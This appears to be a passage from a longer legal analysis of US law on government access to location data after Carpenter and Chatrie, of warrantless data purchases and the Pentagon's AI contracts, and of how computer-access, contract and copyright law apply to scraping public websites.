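The third-party doctrine comes from two cases in the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank and taken the risk that it would tell the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline. Taken to its limit, the doctrine would let the government obtain almost anything an app's maker knows about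 its users.

The Court refused to go that far in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating store robberies had required phone companies, without a warrant, to hand over records of the cell sites that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records located him about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search.

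Chief Justice John Roberts gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. A long record of someone's movements reveals far more than a cheque or a dialled number. Phone users don't share the record in any ordinary sense, because the phone creates it automatically and people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone. Roberts called the ruling narrow. It left open whether police could obtain less than a week of data without a warrant, and it did not consider "other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security".

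### Two hours of location data

On May 20, 2019, a gunman robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data on phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. Theirs covered a 150-metre radius around the credit union.

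Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been in the circle within half an hour of the robbery. It then supplied two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, for nine of them. Finally, it identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor the phone was on.

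In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, found that everything *Carpenter* relied on applied at least as strongly to Location History. It was more precise, and police could use it to reconstruct the past movements of anyone near a place of interest. It was also more like a personal journal, since users could consult and edit it.

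The government argued that two hours of data reveals too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that one trip can reveal a visit to a criminal defence lawyer or a political rally, and that police could pick the most useful two hours from a complete record. She also rejected the claim that a search begins only after the government has learned a certain amount. An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If police could have six hours of data without a warrant, they might ask for the morning's data and then, half an hour later, start again with the afternoon's.

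The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, because users had to switch Location History on and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted people to enable it and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt did not disclose how often or how precisely Google would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice, so the government's approach would have left little protected. In her view, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

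The police had a warrant, so the ruling doesn't mean that they acted unlawfully. The Court left it to a federal appeals court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause. Even if the warrant was defective, Chatrie will probably gain nothing, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good-faith reliance on a warrant.

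Justice Neil Gorsuch provided the sixth vote but would abandon both *Katz* and the third-party doctrine. He thought Chatrie's location data was his own property, and so one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. Google's terms called it the user's information, let him edit, export or delete it, and promised to guard it against unauthorised disclosure. In his view, Chatrie still owned the data even though Google could use it for some purposes, just as a driver who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car.

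Justice Samuel Alito, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, dissented. He compared Google to the bank in *Miller*. Chatrie had received a service in exchange for letting Google use his location, and Google told its users that it might share it with law enforcement. Alito also thought the facts were much weaker than those in *Carpenter*, because the police obtained only two hours of data, the circle centred on a public place and Chatrie could have used his phone without Location History. Barrett wrote separately to say that she accepted *Carpenter*. Like Alito, though, she thought Chatrie could not reasonably expect his public movements to stay private once he had voluntarily disclosed them.

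Alito's most persuasive complaint is about where protection now ends. Police still need no warrant for bank records, even though card payments can reveal the same clinics and political groups as a phone's location. He asked what would happen to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and the majority did not answer. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, a guide to the ruling by the law firm WilmerHale, says that *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law but cover less and less of modern technology.

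### What agencies have bought

Police now normally need a warrant to demand location records from a weather app's maker, but agencies have often bought similar records from brokers without one. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Just Security also describes reports that several branches of the military bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Some of those records included people's browsing history and the contents of their communications.

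The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) paid another agency to buy phone location data from around the world, according to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021). The DIA confirmed that it did not seek warrants before searching the American part of the data. Civilian law enforcement also buys location data. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Internal Revenue Service, the Secret Service, Customs and Border Protection and the wider Department of Homeland Security as buyers in addition to the FBI.

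The full scale of government purchases is unknown, and the Defense Department acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much. The panel that Haines appointed found that the intelligence agencies had no formal common position on what *Carpenter* meant for their purchases (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*).

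### Whether buying is searching

The government mainly argues that buying data, like buying a newspaper, is not a search because it compels nobody to disclose it. In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, companies had to hand over records, whereas a broker chooses to sell them and an agency pays like any other customer.

In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not interpret *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data for intelligence purposes. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says* quotes the passage. According to CyberScoop, the agency also relied on a remark in *Carpenter* excluding business records that might incidentally reveal someone's location. Nextgov reports a further argument, that *Carpenter* concerned data about specific individuals and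 not data bought in bulk.

The law professor Orin Kerr offers a different defense of purchases, based on consent, in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021). He accepts that users may have rights in a company's records about them. But when two people share authority over something, either can generally consent to a search of it, as a flatmate can let the police into a shared kitchen. Kerr argues that companies have this authority over their business records and that a voluntary sale shows consent. His argument doesn't depend on users having lost their expectation of privacy, so *Chatrie* does not directly refute it.

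A related argument is that the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not private companies, so an app that collects locations for advertisers doesn't become a state actor because an agency later buys the data. *End-Running Warrants*, an article on the *Yale Law & Policy Review* website, calls this the "state action problem". The argument defends the app's original collection well but the purchase less well, because the agency that acquires and searches the data is part of the government.

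Critics reply that putting something up for sale does not make it public. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, accepts that police can generally buy what is available to the public, but disputes the widespread assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply to a purchase. Dorf on Law's *Government Purchases of Sensitive Private Data* (2021), a legal blog post, argues that location data might be different because most individuals could not afford the services that sell it, and because the data usually sits in large anonymised blocks until an agency searches them. On this view, the data remains "functionally private" until the government buys it.

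The blog post relies on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. Private citizens could in theory have done the same, but they generally did not. The comparison has a weakness, because the market for location data may grow, and protection that depends on how few people buy the data could then disappear, just as practical obscurity can. Engadget reports that anti-abortion groups have already used such data to target people visiting Planned Parenthood clinics.

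A stronger version of the argument depends on what the person exposed. A woman who walks into a clinic lets people on the street see her, but she doesn't give them a record of everywhere else she went that year. If an app sells such a record, the sale doesn't show that she meant to disclose it. Dorf on Law also argues that many customers never meaningfully agree to the collection of their location data.

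Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* recounts an analogy from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who compares a government data purchase to police paying a landlord $100 for a tenant's spare key. The analogy points to a limit on Kerr's argument, because the Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's home. A court would therefore have to decide whether a company with location data is more like a flatmate or a landlord.

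For Location History, the landlord comparison seems closer, since Kagan wrote that users reasonably regard those records as their own even though Google stores them. A broker's file is a harder case because the people in it have probably never seen it and cannot edit it, and the broker assembled it for its own customers. But the phone companies in *Carpenter* had also created their records for their own purposes, and the Court still protected Carpenter's privacy in them. The Court didn't consider whether the companies could have waived that protection by selling the records.

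### What *Chatrie* decides about purchases

The opinion never mentions government purchases, and its wording supports both sides. Near the beginning, Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which would not cover a purchase. Later she wrote that they conduct a search when they "acquire" them, which would include a purchase. The difference should carry little weight, because the police in this case had compelled Google to produce the data and Kagan had no reason to choose between the words.

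The U.S. Supreme Court weakened several of the government's supporting arguments. An agency can no longer defend a purchase by arguing that the data covers only a few hours. The argument that *Carpenter* protects only specific individuals is also much weaker, because the police in *Chatrie* had no suspect and started with everyone inside the geofence.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has argued that location data raises no Fourth Amendment concern if it is linked to a phone's advertising ID rather than its phone number. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) calls this claim spurious because buyers can work out whom an advertising ID belongs to. The facts of *Chatrie* support this criticism, since Google's data was anonymous until the last step. Gorsuch explicitly treated the first, anonymous step as a search. Kagan did not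 analyse that step separately, so ICE might still argue that no search occurs until an agency identifies someone.

Laperruque and Ringrose conclude that if people keep their privacy in data an app holds, it makes little sense for a payment to remove it. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove is more cautious, answering "Maybe" in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026) to whether the government can still buy data from brokers. His caution seems right, because consent can make a warrantless search lawful even when people have a strong expectation of privacy, and the Court has not decided whether a seller can give that consent. Intelligence agencies can also point to *Carpenter*'s reservation about national security, which *Chatrie* did not address.

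Gorsuch's property approach could help either the user or the government. If an app promised to keep its users' locations private and then sold them, the sale would resemble a valet selling a customer's car. If the terms allowed the sale, an agency could argue that the user had given up the right to object. Most users will not have read those terms, but Gorsuch relied partly on Google's agreement to decide who owned the data.

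Courts have had few chances to rule on these purchases. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, attributes this to the agencies, which go to great lengths to keep purchases out of court documents. Some vendors' contracts forbid agencies to mention the data in legal proceedings. A defendant who does not know that an agency bought his location history cannot challenge the purchase. Even a successful challenge could take years. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the police obtained their warrant.

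### Warrant bills and Section 702

Congress could settle the matter sooner. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, another bipartisan bill, contains similar limits and was still pending in July 2026, according to Just Security.

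A statute would avoid the dispute over whether a seller can consent, because Congress can ban a purchase that the Constitution allows. It would also fit Alito's view that legislatures should have the main responsibility for regulating new methods of investigation. The agencies' worry about falling behind foreign rivals somewhat justifies purchases for foreign intelligence, but it is a weak reason to let police buy records of an American's movements that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company.

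The bills have become part of a wider fight over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the National Security Agency collect the communications of foreigners overseas without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. The Federal Bureau of Investigation can then search the collected messages for an American's communications and read them, also without a warrant. Agencies can therefore obtain Americans' information without a judge's approval by buying it or by searching Section 702 data, and reformers want to end both practices. A 2023 version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act proposed both a warrant requirement for searches of Section 702 data and limits on purchases.

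Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in 2024 and later moved the April 2026 expiry date to June 12. Three days before that deadline, Techdirt published an article by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calling for reform. Richman argued that President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence made limits more urgent because Pulte lacked the national security expertise the law requires for the post. In July, Just Security still described foreign intelligence programmes as collecting Americans' communications without a warrant, which suggests that the practice continued after the deadline.

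### The Pentagon's AI contracts

The legal status of purchased data also became central to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in 2026. The military had been using Anthropic's language model, Claude, on classified systems in a pilot programme. The contract banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to remove those restrictions and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

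The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the restriction on surveillance was unnecessary because the law and Pentagon policies already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the government could lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He said AI could then combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Anthropic therefore wanted the contract to bar the bulk collection of Americans' public information.

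Anthropic and the Pentagon both opposed mass domestic surveillance but disagreed about what it included. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its large warrantless purchases of data as mass surveillance. On that view, a contract allowing any lawful use would let the military use Claude to search the lawfully purchased location histories of millions of Americans. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that Congress and the courts, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. But neither branch had settled whether these purchases need a warrant, so "any lawful use" left the Pentagon to apply its own reading of the law.

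After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept the company out of Pentagon contracts while the litigation continued. In July, Just Security reported no final judgment. By then the Pentagon had announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks.

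The first published text of OpenAI's agreement restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information". Under the Defense Department's rules, a location file that any company can buy may count as publicly available, so the military could have argued that the restriction did not cover it. After criticism, OpenAI published an amended text that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including tracking them with "commercially acquired" personal information.

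The amendment addresses the gap that worried Amodei, and does so more directly than the original text did, but it is still narrower than a ban on bulk collection. If analysts search a worldwide location file for a foreign target and also learn about Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it did not intend to monitor them. Public social media posts that the military scrapes for free are not commercially acquired, so only the general ban on domestic surveillance would cover them.

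## hiQ v. LinkedIn and computer access law

Unlike companies that buy data from a willing seller, companies that scrape websites may face owners who object. American website owners have often invoked the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, against scrapers. The act does not define publicly available information, but courts have had to decide whether scraping a web page that is open to everyone can count as unauthorized access.

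The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. "Without authorization" describes an outsider who has no permission to use the computer. "Exceeds authorized access" describes an insider who may use the computer but takes information from a part that is off limits. The original 1984 version protected only a few kinds of computer, such as those holding national security or financial data. The act now covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, and a victim can sue if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

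### LinkedIn's letter and the first injunction

hiQ Labs used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles that members had opened to everyone. It sold employers two products built on this data. Keeper predicted which of their staff were most likely to leave for another company, and Skill Mapper summarised what their workforce could do. Customers included eBay and Capital One.

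LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015. By 2017 LinkedIn was developing a rival to Skill Mapper, and after that year's conference a LinkedIn marketing director wrote that "knocking out the competition" would make her job easier. The Northern District of California quoted her email in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). About a month after the email, on May 23, 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop copying profiles and warning that any further access would violate the CFAA and other laws.

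hiQ sued. It argued that LinkedIn was unlawfully interfering with its customer contracts, which is a claim under California law. LinkedIn replied that hiQ could have no right to data that it could obtain only by breaking a federal law. In August 2017 Judge Edward Chen issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, which required LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and let hiQ's bots back in.

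The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, uses a sliding scale for preliminary injunctions. The more a party would suffer without the injunction, the less it has to show about its chances of winning. hiQ was likely to go out of business without one, so it only had to raise "serious questions" about the law. *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2019) upheld the injunction because hiQ had raised a serious question about whether the CFAA protects information that anyone can see without permission. Judge Clifford Wallace agreed, but wrote separately because he was concerned that parties were appealing preliminary injunctions to learn an appeals court's view of the merits.

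### *Van Buren* and the gates

LinkedIn asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the ruling. In June 2021 the Court set it aside and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had just decided.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked an acquaintance for a loan. In an FBI sting, the acquaintance offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his valid login. His department allowed searches only for police work, so a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

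In *Van Buren v. United States*, Justice Barrett (2021) wrote for six justices that Van Buren had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The dispute was largely about the word "so". The act defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government thought "so" could refer to any limit on the circumstances of a search, including its purpose. Barrett thought it referred only to the method already mentioned in the definition, using a computer that the person may access. On her reading, an employee who takes a file for a bad reason from a folder they may open commits no crime under this clause, but one who takes a file from a folder they may not open does.

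She described the test for both phrases as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", where "up" means open. A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. Van Buren had access, so his motive did not matter.

In one footnote of the opinion, the Court left open whether only technological limits count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found this confusing because he thought the ruling had answered that question. An analysis on Lawfare pointed out that the next footnote suggests the test might depend on authentication, such as entering the correct password. The uncertainty matters for scraping because, if a written policy counts as a gate, a website might be able to make scraping a federal crime by adding a sentence to its terms.

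### Three kinds of computer

The Ninth Circuit upheld hiQ's injunction again on April 18, 2022. Judge Marsha Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, sorted computers into three kinds:

- those that are open to the general public, so that nobody needs permission;
- those that require permission, which the user has;
- those that require permission, which the user does not have.

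Van Buren's database was a computer of the second kind, because he needed a login and had one. A former employee who gets into a company's files with a colleague's password is using a computer of the third kind. Berzon placed public LinkedIn profiles in the first kind. In her view, the gates test makes sense only where there is a gate, and a public page has none.

LinkedIn argued that its letter had withdrawn whatever permission hiQ once had. Berzon answered that when something is open to everyone by default, people would call the exclusion of one visitor a ban, not a lack of authorisation. She also relied on the act's history, since a 1984 House report compared the offence to "breaking and entering" and the computers that the law first protected were all closed to the public. She added that courts should read the act narrowly where its meaning is in doubt, because it is mainly a criminal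 statute.

There is little difference between banning someone and not authorising them. A shop is open to everyone, but a customer who returns after the manager has banned him may well be trespassing. The better argument is that he is committing trespass rather than burglary. Berzon acknowledged that a website owner might still sue a scraper for trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's property, at least if the scraping caused demonstrable harm.

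LinkedIn also defended its members' privacy. More than 50 million of them had at some point used a setting that stops their contacts from being notified when they update their profiles, and LinkedIn argued that many did not want an employer to guess that they were looking for a new job. Berzon thought their expectations of privacy in a public profile were "uncertain at best". LinkedIn's own policy told members not to post anything they would not want to be public, and LinkedIn sold recruiters a tool that alerted them to profile changes. (The alerts left out members who had used the setting, which makes this second point weaker than it sounds.)

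She was more worried that letting a large platform decide who could use data it did not own and had already made public could create "information monopolies". LinkedIn warned that websites unable to keep scrapers out would put their pages behind passwords, and the public would lose access too. This is a serious drawback of the gate test, since it rewards a website for closing pages that its members wanted open.

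### How hiQ lost

By then hiQ had lost its investors and employees, and it had been dormant since 2019. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), called its success a "Pyrrhic victory" and reported that an unnamed benefactor had been paying for the litigation. Chen dissolved the injunction on August 1, 2022.

That autumn, Chen ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by having contractors create fake accounts to check the identities of its customers' employees. The agreement bans scraping and false identities, and hiQ had accepted it when buying advertising and subscriptions. hiQ pointed out that LinkedIn also warns members in the agreement that others can "see, copy and use" what they share, but Chen ruled that this warning does not give others permission to scrape.

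The judge entered judgment against hiQ only over the fake accounts. Some LinkedIn employees had suspected the scraping as early as 2014, so a jury might have decided that LinkedIn had given up its right to object to it. He also rejected hiQ's claim that LinkedIn had interfered with its contracts, because hiQ blamed its losses on LinkedIn's letter and California law protects letters that lawyers send when they are seriously considering a lawsuit. That claim had supported the injunction for five years.

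LinkedIn's own claim under the CFAA was still undecided when the companies settled in December. Under LinkedIn and hiQ Labs' *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to delete the data and the code and never to scrape LinkedIn again, whether logged in or not. It also conceded that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability for hiQ's data collection practices and use of fake accounts. The judge signed the judgment two days later, according to Mealey's *LinkedIn, HiQ Settle Computer Fraud Suit With Entry Of Injunction* (2022).

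The concession has little legal weight, though it may seem to contradict the Ninth Circuit. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022), a law firm's account, explains that these conclusions set no precedent because the parties agreed to them and the court did not make the findings itself. hiQ was insolvent and had little reason to hold out for a better legal position.

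### When users consent and the platform does not

LinkedIn had relied heavily on an earlier Ninth Circuit case about Power Ventures, a service that let people manage several social networks in one place. *Catching Up on Ninth Circuit CFAA Jurisprudence* (Goldman, 2017) describes how the service worked. Users gave Power their Facebook passwords, and its software logged in and copied or posted content for them. Power did not use the official connection Facebook offered for such services. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power got around the blocks.

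In *Facebook Inc v Power Ventures Inc*, Judge Susan Graber (2016) accepted that Power had implied permission at first, because its users had consented and breaching a website's terms of use does not alone violate the CFAA. After Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, the users' consent was no longer enough. Graber compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If he arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun, the bank can throw him out, and the key does not entitle him to come back.

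Judge Berzon distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures* because Facebook's pages were behind a password and LinkedIn's public profiles were not. This is consistent with the gate test, but the combined result is odd because the presence or absence of a login page mattered more than the consent of the people in the data. Facebook could shut out a service that its users had chosen and trusted with their passwords, while LinkedIn could not use the CFAA to shut out a company that most of its members had never heard of.

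One justification for the *Power Ventures* rule is that a Facebook account also shows what a user's friends have posted for a limited audience, and the user cannot consent for all those friends. Another is that Facebook has to keep its systems secure. Both reasons are weaker when a service retrieves only the user's own posts, but the rule has no exception for that. The same problem arises when people give their passwords to AI agents, as in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

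### Barriers that may not be gates

Many websites have a barrier weaker than a private password, most commonly free registration. Suppose a county puts its property deeds behind an account that anyone with an email address can open. Berzon's opinion treats username and password requirements as gates, but a company that registers under its own name has permission. In the Ninth Circuit, scraping in breach of the county's terms would not by itself violate the act. If the county then closes the company's account and tells it to stay away, *Power Ventures* applies. The login therefore gives the county a power to exclude particular visitors that it would not have over an open page.

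A federal judge in Washington took a narrower view of such logins in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Researchers wanted to create false profiles on hiring websites to test them for discrimination. Drawing on the 2019 hiQ ruling, the judge concluded that this would not violate the CFAA, because a login restricts access only if it checks whether the visitor is entitled to the information, and an account that anyone can create does not. This seems the better reading of "public", but it is harder to reconcile with Berzon's treatment of Facebook, where anyone could also open an account.

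A paywall more clearly restricts access. Berzon relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that treated websites charging for access as restricted under a similar law, the Stored Communications Act. A newspaper's paid archive may therefore be closed under computer access law even though it is publicly available under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley privacy rule and the intelligence agencies' definition.

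The dispute in *hiQ* involved address blocking. LinkedIn blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day. hiQ obtained new internet addresses and made its bots imitate human visitors, but at one point in 2017 LinkedIn was still stopping more than 99% of its requests. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), a federal trial court in California had allowed a CFAA claim against a company that evaded an address block on a public site. Berzon's reasoning in *hiQ* suggests the opposite result, because the page stays open to everyone else. By contrast, a university library that admits only addresses on its own campus excludes the public by default, so its block works much more like a permission requirement.

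A CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, is harder to classify. It applies to every visitor, and Berzon wrote that someone violates the act by getting around "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions". But it does not check who visitors are, and anyone who passes may read the page. Kerr, the law professor who defends government data purchases on the basis of consent, has argued that a CAPTCHA is a speed bump and not a barrier, which fits the footnote on authentication in *Van Buren*. Still, a bot that solves the test is doing what the website tried to prevent. The law firm Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* noted that the Supreme Court did not explain how someone must get past a gate to break the law.

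Rate limits, which cap how many pages a visitor can request in a given time, are the weakest candidates. hiQ avoided LinkedIn's controls partly by sending requests in small batches with random delays. A rate limit restricts how much a visitor can read, not whether they may read it. Its main purpose is usually to protect the servers, and the law on trespass to chattels addresses harm to servers more directly. Anyone who floods a server until it fails may also violate the CFAA's separate provision on damaging computers.

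Finally, a page may lack a password but have an address its owner never published. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a friend found that an AT&T server would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who entered a web address containing that iPad's serial number. Their software guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 email addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA. The Third Circuit threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, but it said in a footnote that the software apparently had not bypassed a password or other code-based barrier.

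Berzon's opinion supports both sides on whether a page at an unlisted address is public. A page without a password has no obvious gate. But she also quoted a congressional report on the Stored Communications Act, which considered information open to the public if the means of reaching it were "widely known" and the visitor met no warnings or other signs of intended privacy. An unlisted address fails the first of those conditions. The answer should probably depend on how hard the address is to guess. A long random link to a shared document works much like a password, but a serial number offers little protection because software can count through the possibilities. The justices in *Florida Star* also divided over whether the test is what people can see or what they are entitled to see, and the gate test mostly favours the former.

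### What the ruling decided

In *hiQ*, Judge Berzon concluded only that hiQ had raised a serious question, and that access to public data was "likely" not to count as unauthorised. Her reasoning is detailed enough to show how the Ninth Circuit would probably decide a final appeal, but hiQ never got one. Many people went further than this and took the ruling to mean that scraping public pages is legal, a reading that lawyers encouraged. Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again* reported that the Ninth Circuit had "held" that automated copying of public pages does not violate the CFAA, and Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Rejects LinkedIn Attempt to Prevent Web Scraping* described the ruling in similar terms.

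The ruling also does not bind courts outside the Ninth Circuit. An appeals court elsewhere could rely on the question that *Van Buren* left open in a footnote and decide that a contract or a clear letter can make access to a public page unauthorized. Even within the Ninth Circuit, the opinion concerns only one federal law. Berzon listed copyright, breach of contract, misappropriation and invasion of privacy among the claims that website owners might still bring, and owners have since tried several of them, including against the scraping company Bright Data.

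The court also did not decide what a company may do with personal data after copying it. If hiQ had copied the profile of the woman in Lyon, it would still have had duties to her under European law, even if opening the page was lawful. Under California's privacy act, a resident's open profile might be exempt, but Keeper's prediction that the resident was about to quit would probably be personal information because it is an inference.

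Later cases have mostly depended on whether the scraper logged in. In *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), a judge in the same California trial court found an advertising analytics company liable under the CFAA for using fake accounts to reach password-protected Facebook pages after Meta had revoked its access. A federal court in Delaware let Ryanair take Booking.com to trial over access to flight-booking pages that required a free account. The jury found for Ryanair in 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because the airline had not proved the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires.

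The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's requirement of damage or loss could defeat many civil claims even when a scraper has bypassed an access barrier. In *Van Buren*, Justice Barrett read the act's definitions of both terms as focusing on technological harm, such as corrupted files, and a careful scraper may cause very little. When the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022, LinkedIn had not alleged any such harm from hiQ's copying of public profiles.

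## Contract and copyright claims over scraping public pages

A website operator that cannot use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to keep scrapers off its open pages can still sue them for breaching its terms of use, overloading its servers or, under copyright law, getting around its technical defences. Any of these claims could stop a scraper from collecting a page that every human visitor may read. The people described on the page are rarely parties to such suits.

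### Terms that a visitor never accepted

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraping tools and ready-made datasets, including one with 615 million Instagram records for $860,000. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, sued Bright Data in January 2023 for breach of contract. Facebook's terms ban collecting data "using automated means" without permission, and Instagram's are similar. Bright Data had accepted both sets of terms when it opened accounts to advertise its services.

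Bright Data answered that it scraped only what anyone could see without logging in. Judge Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who had also handled the hiQ case, agreed in his *Order Denying Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2024). Meta had evidence that Bright Data's software got past CAPTCHAs, but Chen thought this was quite different from getting past a password.

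The contract claim depended on the word "use", because Meta's terms governed "your use" of its products. Chen took this to mean what account holders do while logged in. A visitor without an account never sees the terms and so cannot agree to them, and the same was true of Bright Data when it scraped without logging in. Facebook's 2009 terms had covered visitors "whether or not" they were registered members, but Meta had since removed that clause. Chen accepted that Meta also had reasonable arguments, since the ban on automated collection does not mention accounts, but courts resolve doubts about a standard-form contract against the company that wrote it.

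Meta also argued that its ban on scraping still applied after Bright Data closed its accounts in December 2022. Chen thought this would be absurd, because someone who opened a Facebook account and deleted it minutes later would permanently lose a right that people who had never joined still had.

According to *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data* (McCarthy, 2024), the ruling surprised most observers. Even more surprisingly, Meta dropped the case in February 2024 and gave up its right to appeal. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's reading of one company's terms, and the same judge, Chen, had ruled in 2022 that hiQ broke LinkedIn's ban on scraping. Meta could restore the 2009 clause, though a court might still find that visitors who had never seen it had not agreed to it. A login page would bind visitors more reliably.

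### Posts that the platform does not own

X Corp., which runs the social network X, brought similar claims against Bright Data and initially lost in May 2024, for a different reason. Judge William Alsup ruled that federal copyright law displaced X's claims over the copying and sale of its users' posts.

The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts usually ask whether a claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind. The law firm Skadden's analysis, *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024), describes a split among federal appeals courts over whether a contract counts as that element. Alsup relied on a broader principle, conflict preemption, under which state law may not undermine the purposes of a federal statute.

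Alsup (2024) restated his reasons in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* that November. People who post on X keep their copyright and give the company only a non-exclusive licence, so X has no right under copyright law to stop others from copying the posts. X was trying to obtain that right through its terms, which would interfere with users' choice about who may copy their posts and deprive copiers of defences that copyright law gives them. It would also let X control facts such as follower lists, which copyright law leaves free to use. Alsup compared X to a historian who fills a book with other people's quotations and raw facts, then objects when a second historian copies only those.

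Unlike copyright, contracts bind only the people who agree to them. That difference matters less when a platform imposes the same terms on everyone who wants to read most of its posts. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, praised Alsup's approach partly because it avoids a line of Ninth Circuit cases that let contract claims survive the usual test. An appeals court might reject the approach for that same reason.

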